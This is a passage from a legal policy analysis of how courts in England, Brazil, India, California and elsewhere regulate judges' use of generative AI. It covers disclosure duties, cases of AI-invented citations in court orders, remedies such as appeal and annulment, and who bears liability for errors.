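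The public needs a list of the court's AI tools and their purposes, which journalists, researchers and voters can debate, because a sentence in one judgment is of little use to them. The court's administration needs to know who uses which tool, so that it can train people and trace the affected cases if a tool is faulty. Suppose a transcription tool drops the word "not" from some answers for two weeks in March. With a searchable record, the court could find the 300 hearings involved in an afternoon instead of reading every judgment for a note that the tool was used. An auditor needs the tool's output and version, because a judge's statement that she used AI doesn't show whether the tool worked.

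### What judges have to reveal

| | The parties | The public | The court's administration | An auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | No general duty | The guidance is online | Judges discuss AI use with their staff | No provision in the guidance |
| Brazil | General notice; mention in the decision is optional | National list of AI applications with their risk class | Automatic record of AI-assisted drafting | Labelled logs |
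| India (draft) | Notice where a tool "materially assists"; the court declares its own use | Annual report | AI register | In-house audits only |
| California | Judges "should consider" disclosure | Label on work that is entirely AI output | Left to each court | Left to each court |
| CEPEJ | Right to know which elements AI assisted | No specific duty | Documents any use in decision-making | Independent technical audits |

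The English position on disclosure rests on one sentence in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance: judges "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. This treats AI as a kind of preparation, like a memo from a judicial assistant. "Generally" allows exceptions, but the guidance lists none, so a judge who uses a tool to draft half the reasons has to decide alone whether that still counts as preparation.

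The guidance does advise judges to discuss with their clerks and assistants how they use AI. Anyone using it on a laptop from the courts service or the ministry also needs a service manager's approval. Discussion within the court is a sensible place to start, since several American judges in the federal survey were not sure how their own staff use AI.

Brazil distinguishes more clearly between what courts must record and what they must tell the public. Under article 19 of CNJ Resolution 615, a judge who used generative AI to help write a decision may mention it in the text or leave it out. Either way, the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. Article 33 requires courts to tell users in plain language when a service uses AI and that a human makes the final decision, but notices and leaflets are enough. A litigant can therefore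 learn that the court uses AI but not whether it used AI on their case.

The resolution's first article suggests why. It provides that people will know about AI use, where applicable, as long as this does not harm the efficiency or credibility of judicial decisions. That condition is odd, because people have good reason to ask how a judge wrote a decision if knowing would make it less credible.

The CEPEJ guidelines call for the most disclosure, although they are not binding. Under them, courts should document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making, and the parties have a right to know which elements of a decision it assisted. The guidelines don't define "element", so it is unclear whether a judge could comply by writing that AI summarised the pleadings or would have to mark individual paragraphs.

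CEPEJ also wants all parties to have equal access to AI-generated outputs. Applied literally, this would help the tenant more than any notice, because their lawyer could read the summary and see what was missing. But it is in tension with CEPEJ's provision that judges need not justify departing from an AI suggestion. A losing party who has read an AI draft in their favour will want to know why the judge rejected it, and will probably raise the question on appeal.

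### "Substantial", "entirely" and "materially"

California raised its threshold for disclosing AI use within half a year. The Judicial Council of California's summary sheet *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* describes the model policy of February 2025, under which courts would label written or visual work for the public if AI generated "a substantial portion" of it. The council used the same test in the draft rule it sent out for comment that spring. The final text, in the council's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), requires a label only if the finished work "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". The label must name the system and describe how the court used it.

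If a clerk asks an AI tool for a 900-word leaflet on eviction hearings and adds the court's phone number, nobody has to label the leaflet, because it no longer consists entirely of AI output. Yet every statement of law in it came from the tool. An unedited AI translation of a leaflet that a lawyer wrote does need a label. That label usefully warns readers that an odd phrase may be a mistake, but readers of the AI-written leaflet need a warning more.

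A rule requiring disclosure of "substantial" AI use would have covered the leaflet, but it invites arguments about what percentage of the text counts as substantial. Counting words would also miss some important uses. If the clerk rewrote every sentence, the leaflet would contain no AI wording, even though the tool had chosen all of its content.

Like the rest of the Californian rule, the labelling duty does not apply to judges when they decide cases. Under a separate standard, judges deciding cases "should consider whether to disclose" AI use in content they provide to the public. A judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has complied. Neither text defines a judge's "adjudicative role", so it is unclear which of them applies to a press summary of a judgment.

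The council's AI task force explained this light-touch approach in a report published with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). It had received 19 comments, and six commenters wanted to keep AI out of adjudicative tasks such as writing opinions and orders. The task force replied that judicial ethics rules probably already stop judges from having AI decide issues or write opinions for them. It added that a ban on AI in any task that may affect the substance of a decision would cover research tools from trusted legal publishers and even grammar checkers. A disclosure duty can be too broad in the same way, though an unnecessary disclosure does much less harm than an unnecessary ban.

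Regulation 43 of the Supreme Court of India's draft would require a court to tell the parties in good time if a tool materially assists with case management, document analysis or judicial administration in a way that may affect their proceedings. The draft does not define "materially". Scheduling a hearing probably doesn't count as material assistance, unless the only eyewitness can't attend on the chosen date. Summarising the evidence surely does. The regulation's list of areas omits drafting the reasons for a decision, which is the use the parties have most cause to ask about.

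The rest of the regulation may make the threshold pointless. It extends the duty to every use that the draft permits, and it separately requires the court to declare "any" AI use of its own on a prescribed form. If "any" is taken literally, a registry clerk whose tool spots a missing signature must complete the form. The regulation doesn't specify who receives the form.

In India, no authority may relax the ban on using an "undisclosed" AI system where it may materially affect a party's rights or liberty. A court that used an approved tool for a permitted task, such as summarising the evidence, might therefore breach the ban if it didn't tell the parties.

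### Use that Brazil's system cannot see

Brazil's automatic record covers tools that run through the court's own system, but many judges there may lawfully use private AI subscriptions. If a judge puts a public pleading into her own chatbot account and copies two paragraphs of the answer into a decision, the court's records will not show where those paragraphs came from.

Judges must report this use to the court, which has no other way to learn of it, but the resolution leaves the form of the report to later regulation. If judges have to report only which products they subscribe to, the court will know what training to offer but won't be able to find the decisions affected by a faulty product.

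Judges also have the least reason to report the riskiest uses. A judge who uploaded a sealed file to an AI tool would be reporting their own breach, while one who only polished the wording of a public notice has nothing to lose. The national statistics will therefore probably be most complete for the safest uses. The parties can't supply the missing information, because judges don't have to mention AI in their decisions.

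A simple improvement would be to require judges to state, when they file a decision, whether any AI tool outside the court's system helped write it. Some would answer falsely, but most would find it harder to lie about a particular case than to put off a report.

### VP Evans v HMRC

Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, disclosed his use of AI in *VP Evans v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a First-tier Tribunal case. It concerns eleven appeals over capital gains tax and offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The appellants wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to hand over five categories of documents. McNall decided the application without a hearing. He found HMRC's earlier search inadequate and ordered a further one, along with the release of correspondence about the appellants' own affairs. He refused them HMRC's internal documents and its exchanges with foreign tax authorities.

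In eight paragraphs after the ruling, McNall wrote that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, through his official judicial account, mainly to summarise the documents. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and not used AI for legal research. He thought the case suitable because the parties had put their whole positions in writing, and because he had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest.

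McNall noted, in the guidance's words, that he had no general duty to reveal any of this. This was the first decision for which he had used AI, and he explained that use anyway. He also cited a 2024 practice direction in which the Senior President of Tribunals encouraged full use of tools that help produce decisions swiftly. An Upper Tribunal ruling limits such use by requiring that a fair reading of the decision make clear that the judge exercised independent judgment. McNall wrote that the weighing of the arguments and the terms of the order had been "entirely mine".

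A ruling that a UK tribunal judge used AI to draft appears to be the first published UK decision of its kind, according to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*. McGurk (2025), in *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, calls the decision otherwise unremarkable.

In the statement, McNall names the tool and the task, and says he did not use AI for legal research, the use most likely to worry a lawyer. The statement is about a page long and reveals nothing about how his thinking developed. But "principally" implies that he also used AI for something else, which he does not describe. He also does not explain how he checked the summaries, or whether the decision's account of the parties' arguments includes any of the summaries' wording. Both sides learned about the AI use when they received the decision, too late to object or ask for the summaries.

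Disclosure was also easy in McNall's case. A judge who had used AI to compare two witnesses' accounts of an assault would have more to explain and more reason to keep quiet. If disclosure stays voluntary, the published examples will probably make judges' use of AI look more cautious than it is.

### What courts ask of lawyers, witnesses and experts

Some courts require court users to disclose AI use in every filing. India's draft, the broadest, requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a document, pleading or piece of evidence to attach a signed declaration. The court may then ask which system they used, how much it contributed and how they checked the result.

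American disclosure rules vary by district and even by judge. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report on rules for court users in England and Wales, collects examples. In the Northern District of Texas, anyone who files a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, under a separate heading. The judge can then ask which parts the AI produced. José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, requires filers to identify the AI-generated passages up front, name the tool, explain how they used it and certify that they checked every citation.

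Other courts generally require disclosure only when they ask for it. In New Zealand, lawyers need to disclose their use of AI only if the court requests it. Singapore's courts don't require disclosure in advance either, but may ask a court user to declare that they followed the official guidance. English judges may ask a litigant without a lawyer what checks they made if a filing looks as if a chatbot wrote it. Lawyers in England generally need not mention AI if they use it responsibly, though this depends on the context.

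In New South Wales, the disclosure duty depends on the kind of document. An affidavit or witness statement must declare that AI did not generate its content. In written submissions, the author may use AI but must confirm that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant.

The Civil Justice Council proposed a similar division in its interim report. For pleadings and written arguments, it thought naming a responsible lawyer was enough. Its working group said that lawyers' ordinary software increasingly contains AI, so it may soon be hard to tell when someone has used AI. The group also feared that a statement about AI would prompt further questions and cause delay. It was wary of requiring people to name the tool, because this might suggest that the tool rather than the lawyer was responsible for the content.

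For trial witness statements, however, the council proposed a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate the content. This would rule out using AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase the witness's evidence, but not to transcribe it. Experts could use AI but would have to name the tools and explain how they used them. The report cites a survey of 525 expert witnesses in which 20% had used AI in that role. It also cites an American case in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally gave the court false information.

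This division makes sense because a judge can test a legal argument by reading the cases it cites, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But a witness statement is valuable because it contains what the witness remembers. If a tool changes "I think the light was red" to "the light was red" to improve the prose, the judge can't tell that the witness was unsure.

### Why courts ask more of parties than of themselves

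There are reasonable arguments for requiring more disclosure from parties than from judges. Parties, unlike judges, are trying to win, and fake citations first became a public problem in their filings. A judge with many briefs to read can use disclosures to decide which to check most carefully. Judges must already give reasons that the parties can read and challenge, and they have never had to reveal which paragraphs a law clerk drafted.

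The comparison with law clerks is the best of these arguments, but it has limits. A clerk works for the court, owes it confidentiality and must stay out of cases in which they have an interest. An AI supplier can have an interest too. If a company sues Microsoft in an English court, the chatbot approved for judges is the defendant's product, and the claimant might reasonably ask the judge not to use it for that case.

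The argument from published reasons depends on the reasons being the judge's own. Published reasons are supposed to record why the judge reached the result, so in that respect they resemble a witness statement more than a lawyer's argument. The Civil Justice Council excluded judges from its report, but its reasoning would support requiring them to disclose using AI to draft findings about evidence, but not using it to help find precedents, which any reader can look up.

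Judges write most of both sets of rules, so self-interest may also play a part. The public also has fewer ways to press courts for disclosure than it has with other public bodies. Pinsent Masons reports that, after a freedom of information request, a British tribunal ordered HMRC to confirm whether it held information about the use of generative AI in a team that checks tax credits for research. But the UK's Freedom of Information Act does not cover courts acting as courts, so a litigant could not use it to find out how a judge had prepared a ruling.

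Disclosure duties for lawyers and judges differ least in England, where the guidance does not require responsible lawyers or judges to disclose AI use routinely. They differ most in American districts where a lawyer must identify each AI-generated passage while the judge may have no duty to disclose.

### Could a reader tell anyway?

Disclosure would matter less if people could recognise AI text reliably. The English guidance lists signs to look for in filings, including persuasive writing that contains obvious errors, but these are mostly signs of careless use. A judge who corrects the spelling and checks the citations will leave few of them.

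Early software for detecting AI-written text was unreliable. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and withdrew it within six months. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly classed, on average, 61% of 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. This is worrying for countries such as India and Pakistan, where many judges write in English as a second language.

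Newer detectors are much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best detector they tested made almost no mistakes on longer passages. But they used everyday writing such as news and reviews. Judgments contain long quotations from statutes, and stock phrases that judges have copied from one another for decades, so detectors could make more mistakes on them.

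Even a good detector can wrongly flag many judgments if few judges use AI for drafting. Assume that 50 of 1,000 judgments contain AI-drafted reasons, and that a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It flags 45 judgments correctly and 19 wrongly, so about three in ten flagged judgments contain no AI-drafted reasons. A court could use such a tool to estimate how common AI drafting is, but not as the only evidence against a particular judge. India's draft would create an authority to maintain verification standards and tools for AI-generated content in court, and it should settle how the results can be used as evidence before anyone uses the tools on a judgment.

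Detectors also check only for AI-written text. If McNall had read AI summaries and then written every word of his decision himself, no detector could have revealed the summaries. The same is true of a judge who asks a chatbot which side should win and then writes the reasons unaided. A rule that depends on detection will therefore miss some of the uses that most influence a decision.

### Is disclosure worth the trouble?

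The main argument for disclosure is that a fair hearing lets each side respond to whatever may influence the judge. If an AI summary shapes how the judge sees the evidence, the parties should be able to correct it. This argument supports notice before the decision, which few of these rules clearly require. Disclosure in the judgment itself mainly helps a party decide whether to appeal.

A common objection to disclosure is that it carries a stigma, and there is good evidence for this outside the courts. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments involving people such as professors, managers and analysts. Those who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who did not. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory did not remove the effect. But people lost even more trust when somebody else exposed their use of AI.

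Judges might lose more trust than managers because people expect them to decide personally, or they might lose less because they hold a respected office. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public about AI and human judges. People considered the human proceedings fairer, apparently because they expected a human to be more accurate and to consider the case more thoroughly. Giving the litigant a hearing and making the AI's decision easier to interpret narrowed the gap. The study was about AI that replaces judges rather than assists them, but it suggests that a disclosure should explain what the judge checked, because people told only that AI assisted with a decision may imagine the worst.

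Stigma gives judges a reason to conceal their use of AI, especially if nobody is likely to find out. Under a voluntary rule, judges who disclose their use face a stigma that colleagues who stay silent avoid. A compulsory rule at least requires all of them to disclose, although it won't stop a judge who is determined to hide it.

Trivial disclosures are a more practical problem. If every order discloses the use of a grammar checker, readers will soon skip all disclosures, including one that says AI summarized the medical evidence. India's declaration of "any" use runs this risk.

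Courts should not hand over judges' prompts, because judges need to be able to try out a view and abandon it without the parties watching. A judge who is about to rule for a tenant may, for example, ask an AI tool for the best argument against the tenant. The secrecy of deliberation is a weaker objection to disclosing which tool a judge used and for what task. Disclosing these, as McNall did, reveals no more about a judge's thinking than saying in what order the judge read the file.

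On balance, judges should disclose when they use AI to summarise or assess disputed evidence, or to draft their reasons. They need not give notice in each case when they use it for spelling, scheduling or finding precedents, and a public list of the court's tools is enough to alert a party who is suing one of the suppliers. Judges should give notice of AI summaries before they rule. In McNall's case this would have taken little effort. When the parties agreed to a decision without a hearing, the tribunal could have told them in one sentence that the judge planned to have Copilot summarise their submissions, and given them a week to object.

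## Who answers for an error and what a wronged party can do

Nearly every set of court rules makes the judge answer for an AI error in a ruling, just as judges have always answered for their clerks' drafting errors. The English guidance holds judges personally responsible for material issued in their name. Brazil's resolution leaves the judge fully responsible for a decision and for the information in it. CEPEJ gives judges "ultimate and exclusive responsibility" for their decisions, whatever technology they used.

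Regulation 8 of the Supreme Court of India committee's draft holds the officer who made a decision exclusively accountable for it. It also bars the officer from avoiding accountability by pointing to AI output, the opacity of a "Black Box" system or a hallucination. Without this bar, a judge could argue that she should not be blamed for trusting a large model's answer because nobody can explain how the model reached it.

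However, the ban covers only a "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful decision". A ruling that cites an invented case is palpably wrong once someone looks the case up. The error is harder to see in the order evicting the tenant, which looks regular to anyone who hasn't read page 94 of the file, where the payment that the AI summary left out is recorded.

Exclusive accountability also fits poorly with the rest of the draft. A Designated Officer, who may be a clerk, must "take responsibility" for a particular tool, and supplier contracts must divide liability between the court and the supplier. The drafters probably meant, but did not write, that the judge answers for the decision, the officer for supervising the tool, and the supplier for defects in the tool.

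### Who pays for the damage

CEPEJ's guidelines separate responsibility for the decision from responsibility for the damage. The state should take responsibility for any harm caused by judicial errors or failures of generative AI, and may not use the technology's autonomy or complexity as a defence to avoid paying. As written, this offers a wronged party more than any of the other main texts. But the guidelines are not binding, and they tie the state's responsibility to "existing principles of governmental liability". In many countries those principles exclude most judicial decisions, so a state could follow the guideline fully and still compensate almost no one.

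India's draft relies on an indemnity that each supplier must give the court. Litigants cannot enforce it, and it helps them only if the court owes them money. Where the law protects judges and courts from claims for damages, the supplier has nothing to reimburse and the litigant bears the loss.

The draft gives parties one remedy of their own. Under regulation 52, anyone harmed by a prohibited use of AI can apply to the court where the system was used, which must hear them and make whatever order it thinks fit. But searching for precedents is a permitted use, so a party who lost because of an invented precedent would have to argue that the judge's failure to disclose the tool made the use prohibited, or else rely on an ordinary appeal. The application also goes to the court that made the mistake, and possibly to the same judge.

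Most of the other remedies are much older than AI. The table gives the usual position, though details vary by country.

| Remedy | Who can start it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Correction or withdrawal | A party, or the judge | A mistake that the judge is willing and able to put right |
| Appeal | A party, often only with permission | An error that affected the result |
| Annulment | A party; in some systems the appeal judges themselves | A defect so basic that the decision cannot stand |
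| Recusal (the judge steps aside) | A party, or the judge | A reasonable doubt about the judge's impartiality |
| Discipline | Usually anyone | Misconduct, which is more than a wrong decision |
| Damages | The person harmed | A loss, its cause, and a defendant without immunity |

### Two American judges withdraw their orders

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities case against CorMedix. It contained quotations that do not appear in the cases it cited, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Defence lawyers pointed out the errors in a letter on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion. Neals (2025) later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers already banned this, but only by word of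 mouth, and have since put the ban in writing.

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that lasts until a fuller hearing, on 20 July 2025. According to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley (2025), the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the statute and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the file. The defendants asked for a correction, the plaintiffs did not object, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it. According to Wingate (2025), a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order from public documents. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and the clerks attach a printed copy of each cited case to the final version.

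Both judges said, in nearly the same words, that someone had put an early draft on the public record before the usual checks, "a draft that should have never been docketed". If so, nobody reviewed either text, and the two cases are not evidence of how well review works. A law professor quoted in the same news report said the excuses raise the question of whether judges regularly publish drafts.

Withdrawal was quick and cheap for the parties, taking only three days in Wingate's case, but it left the judge in control of the record. Wingate removed the faulty order from public view, and in August he called its errors "clerical". He later said he meant a failure to check information, rather than mistakes in the core legal reasoning. That description understates the errors, since the order misquotes the statute. Neals's final opinion mentions the withdrawn draft in a footnote, but the passage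 he quotes from it does not mention AI.

The judges gave these accounts in October, after Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them both. Most litigants cannot expect a senator to write to the judge in their case. The federal courts' administrative office keeps no statistics on withdrawn opinions, according to an October post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), so nobody knows how often judges quietly correct such mistakes.

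### Appeals in Georgia and Andhra Pradesh

If the judge does not correct the mistake, the wronged party can appeal. In Georgia, Nimat Shahid wanted to reopen her divorce. Her husband had served the papers by publishing a notice, and she argued that he had not tried hard enough to find her after she moved to Texas. The trial court refused, in an order that cited two cases that do not exist. Her husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing and appeared to have drafted the order. Judges in many American state courts rely on lawyers to draft such orders (The Volokh Conspiracy, July 2025).

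On appeal, Shahid pointed out that the trial court's order cited fake cases. Esaam's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief with seven more invented cases and four real ones that had nothing to do with the argument. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025), writing for the appeal court, vacated the order, directed the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed. The court made no finding on who, or what, had put the fake cases into the order.

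Shahid's appeal succeeded because of the fake citations. She had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one, Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial court followed the law. The panel held that citing two nonexistent cases rebutted the presumption. An order with equally bad reasoning but real citations would probably have been upheld. Shahid won only a new hearing, about twenty months after she first asked the court to reopen the case.

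Georgia's Supreme Court dealt with a more serious example in May 2026. A trial court had denied a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder. The prosecutor admitted using AI to draft the trial court's order, according to the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. The Supreme Court vacated the order, sent the case back and suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026).

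Neither Georgia trial judge is known to have used AI, so a rule on judges' own use of AI would not have prevented either mistake. But both judges would have caught the problem if they had looked up the cases cited in their orders before issuing them.

The Indian courts disagreed about whether a fake citation matters when the result is right. The Supreme Court of India's *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026) began with a property dispute in Andhra Pradesh. The trial court appointed a lawyer to record the physical features of the land, and the defendants objected to the lawyer's report. In August 2025 the trial court dismissed their objections, relying on four decisions. The defendants told the High Court that all four were fake.

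The High Court agreed that AI had invented the cases. According to the legal news site Verdictum, it told trial courts to stay vigilant and apply their own minds when using AI. It considered the objections itself, found they had no merit and upheld the order. On this approach, the fake cases did not affect the outcome because the defendants would have lost anyway.

In February 2026 two Supreme Court judges took a much harsher view. They wrote that relying on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and that legal consequences would follow. They temporarily barred the trial court from using the report, asked for the views of the government's law officers and the lawyers' regulator, and appointed a senior lawyer to assist them. This was a preliminary order, so it did not settle what the consequences should be.

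### Annulment in three countries

The same two judges went further on 2 July 2026, in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*. A bank had begun insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects before the National Company Law Tribunal. The tribunal's ruling relied on precedents that AI had made up, and an appeal tribunal upheld it without noticing. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments* reports that the bank swore its lawyers had never cited these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

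The Supreme Court set aside both rulings and told the tribunal to decide the case again, preferably within two weeks. It held that a ruling based on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of law", the news agency IANS (2026) reported in *SC Zero Tolerance for AI-Generated Fake Judgments*. The judges also said they were resolved to adopt AI as an aid, with a human in the loop at every stage.

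In October 2025, an appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled the robbery conviction of a man who had been sentenced to two and a half years in prison. The trial judge's written decision contained a line, evidently from a chatbot's reply to the judge, offering a redrafted section "ready to copy and paste". The appeal judges raised this themselves. They found no fake precedents, but they could not tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own, and they held that a judge may not delegate the decision. They ordered a new trial before a different judge and referred the matter to the province's highest court.

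Colombia's Constitutional Court reached the opposite result in judgment T-323 of 2024. A judge in Cartagena had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for the treatment of a child with autism. He ruled for the child and included in his ruling several questions he had asked ChatGPT, with its answers. The Court upheld this use because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT, so AI had not replaced him. But it told judges to disclose and check what they take from AI, and ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines.

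### Does using AI make a decision void?

None of these courts annulled a decision merely because someone had used AI. The Colombian court considered whether the judge had let AI decide for him. The High Court of Andhra Pradesh considered whether the result was wrong. India's Supreme Court considered it enough that the ruling rested on fake law. The judges in Chubut annulled a conviction because they could not tell who had done the reasoning.

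These tests would give very different results for the judge who signs an AI draft after forty seconds. In India his decision would probably stand if the draft cited real cases. In Chubut it might not stand if he left the chatbot's remark in the text, but if he deleted that line, the appeal judges would see no sign of the chatbot. The Colombian test comes closest to addressing the real problem, which is that he formed no view of his own, but it requires evidence of what he thought before he opened the chatbot. The judge in Cartagena supplied some of that evidence by publishing his questions, which a less honest judge would not have done.

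The High Court's approach in *Gummadi* is more defensible than the Supreme Court's language suggests. If the objections to the land report were hopeless, a second hearing would cost both sides money without changing the result. Annulment can also punish the wrong party. In *Pooja*, the bank had not cited the fake precedents, yet it lost a ruling that two tribunals had given it. The argument against the High Court's approach is that parties are entitled to real reasons from the first court, and that trial judges have little incentive to check citations if a higher court will always correct the errors.

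According to *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct* (Mittal, 2026), the *Pooja* ruling makes judgments based on fake precedents void. This also raises a practical problem, because in many legal systems a party can challenge a void order long after the time for an appeal has passed. Suppose a court orders the sale of a house, a family buys it, and two years later someone discovers that one of the ten cases cited in the judgment is invented. The family should not lose its home over that citation if the other nine cases support the order.

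A better rule would require appeal courts to annul a decision unless they are confident that the judge made it and that the result would have been the same without the false material. If they are confident of both, they could correct the reasons and let the result stand. The judge's carelessness would be a matter for discipline, whichever party won.

### Recusal and discipline

Recusal is rarely the right remedy for an AI error. In England a party must show that a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, and American federal law has a similar test. A judge who trusted a bad summary was careless, but not biased. The argument for recusal is stronger if the tool's supplier is a party to the case, or if the judge's prompts show that she had made up her mind before the hearing. India's draft leaves these questions to the Bangalore Principles, an international code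 of judicial conduct from 2002.

Recusal makes more sense after an annulment. The Chubut court sent the case to a new judge, presumably because the first one had already found the man guilty. A party whose case goes back to the same judge has good reason to ask for a different one, since the same judge may be tempted to reach the same result and support it with better citations.

Disciplinary bodies usually accept complaints from anyone, but they do not punish judges for getting a decision wrong, because that would threaten judicial independence. In the American federal courts, for example, a chief judge can dismiss a complaint that directly relates to the merits of a ruling. The better view is that a judge who relies on a fake case without looking it up has failed to take care, which a disciplinary body can assess without deciding who should have won. The judge could still argue that the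 complaint is about the ruling.

The Indian judges took that view when they called reliance on fake cases misconduct, and in *Pooja* they described it as a serious lapse by judges, as Mittal reports. But in the follow-up IANS describes, the court directed the Bar Council of India to set up a committee on lawyers who cite fake precedents, even though the bank said the fakes in that case came from the tribunal.

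India's draft has a similar weakness. Violations of its absolute prohibitions go to the AI committee, which can order "remedial measures", and the draft's only example is suspending the AI system. That makes sense if the software was faulty, but it does little about a judge who signs whatever the software produces. By contrast, the court can make any order it thinks fit against lawyers and litigants who file false AI-generated material.

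In the American cases, the staff faced consequences first. Wingate and Neals wrote that they had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's and the intern's conduct. In a later speech, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley argued that blaming staff helps explain the errors but does not excuse them, just as a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. Courts sanction lawyers for AI errors far more often than judges are disciplined for them. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a growing number of cases against lawyers.

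### Why damages are so hard to get

In many countries, judges are immune from claims for damages over judicial acts. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court applied this immunity even to a judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter, because approving the request was a judicial act. The daughter was told that she was having her appendix out. A lawsuit against a judge for failing to check a citation would therefore be unlikely to succeed.

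Judges are immune from suit because somebody loses almost every contested case, and many losers would sue the judge if they could. A judge who worried about being sued might also favour the party with more money for lawyers. These are good reasons to protect the judge personally, but weaker reasons to deny an injured person any remedy.

In some places a wronged party can claim against the state, within narrow limits. English law allows damages for a judge's good-faith mistake mainly when it led to unlawful detention. In the European Union, a state may have to pay if its highest courts manifestly breach EU law. A defendant held for four months because of an AI error might therefore recover something in England, but the evicted tenant almost certainly would not.

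The supplier does not have the same immunity as the judge, but the tenant has no contract with it. The tenant would probably sue for negligence, and the supplier would reply that the court's rules required the judge to check the summary and that her failure to check it caused the loss. A rule that makes the judge solely responsible therefore gives the supplier its best defence.

Past AI litigation offers little encouragement to a party harmed by a court's own AI tool. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) reviewed 559 American federal court opinions involving AI and found that outcomes depended less on where AI had caused harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise. Excluding disputes about the use of AI in litigation itself, companies made up 77% of the defendants and government bodies 7%. A claim against a court would therefore be unusual, and courts are also better protected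 from lawsuits than most defendants.

### What judge-only responsibility misses

In four of the eight cases above, someone other than the judge seems to have introduced the AI text. An intern and a law clerk did so in the federal cases, and lawyers apparently did in Georgia. Holding the judge responsible is still fair, because the judge issued the ruling, but it does not prevent the next error if the judge was not the cause. For example, if a supplier's update makes a summarising tool drop page references from long files, every judge who uses it will make similar mistakes, and disciplining one of them will not fix the tool. As Ben Green warned, blaming the judge alone also lets the institution avoid responsibility.

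The way these cases came to light also suggests which errors may go undetected. In six, someone noticed invented cases, quotations or people. In Chubut the judge left a chatbot's remark in the text, and in Colombia the judge disclosed his use himself. None began with a party noticing that an AI summary had left out a fact. Such omissions may be rare, or parties may have blamed them on the judge's inattention and never suspected a tool. A party who does not know about the tool, like the tenant, can still appeal on the ground that the judge ignored the evidence, but cannot ask for the summary, complain about the supplier or warn other tenants. With disclosure like McNall's in *VP Evans v HMRC*, a party would at least know that there was a summary to ask for.

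There is a serious argument for making the judge alone answer for errors. When several people share responsibility, each has a reason to rely on the others. The clerk assumes that the judge will check the citations, the judge assumes that the clerk already has, and the supplier points to terms of use that tell customers to verify everything. Only the judge sees the whole decision and can stop it from going out, so the judge is best placed to prevent errors. India's ban on excuses follows the same reasoning.

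But this argument is about who must take care, and that need not be the person who pays. Employers often have to pay for their employees' negligence, but employees still take care because they can lose their jobs. In the same way, a state could compensate people harmed by AI errors in court while the judge remained fully answerable to the appeal court and the disciplinary body. This would not weaken the judge's incentive to be careful, because an immune judge already pays nothing.

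CEPEJ's two principles, read together, point towards this arrangement, but CEPEJ would have to drop the reference to existing principles of liability to make much difference. The state could then recover the money from the supplier under their contract if the tool was defective. The evicted tenant would still have to prove that the missing bank statement changed the result, but would not have to work out whether the clerk, the judge or the software had missed it.

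## How compliance is checked and which provisions can be enforced

The evicted tenant could prove that the AI summary left out the bank statement only if the court had kept the summary. Keeping such records depends on administrative routines that start long before a judge opens a file. Brazil's Resolution 615 and India's draft regulations set out these routines in detail, and England has much lighter ones.

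### From approval to suspension

The table lists the steps in order, based on Brazil's resolution as issued in March 2025. Sinapses is a national platform on which Brazilian courts store, test, share and audit AI models.

| Step | Brazil | India (draft) | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Court sets the risk class; impact assessment if high-risk | Technical and ethical impact assessment | Steering group checks security and data protection |
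| Closed trial | Courts can test models on Sinapses | Optional; no output may enter a real case | Pilots |
| Register | Sinapses, with a public list | One per court; the court may limit publication | Not in the guidance |
| Usage log | Automatic | No general duty | Not in the guidance |
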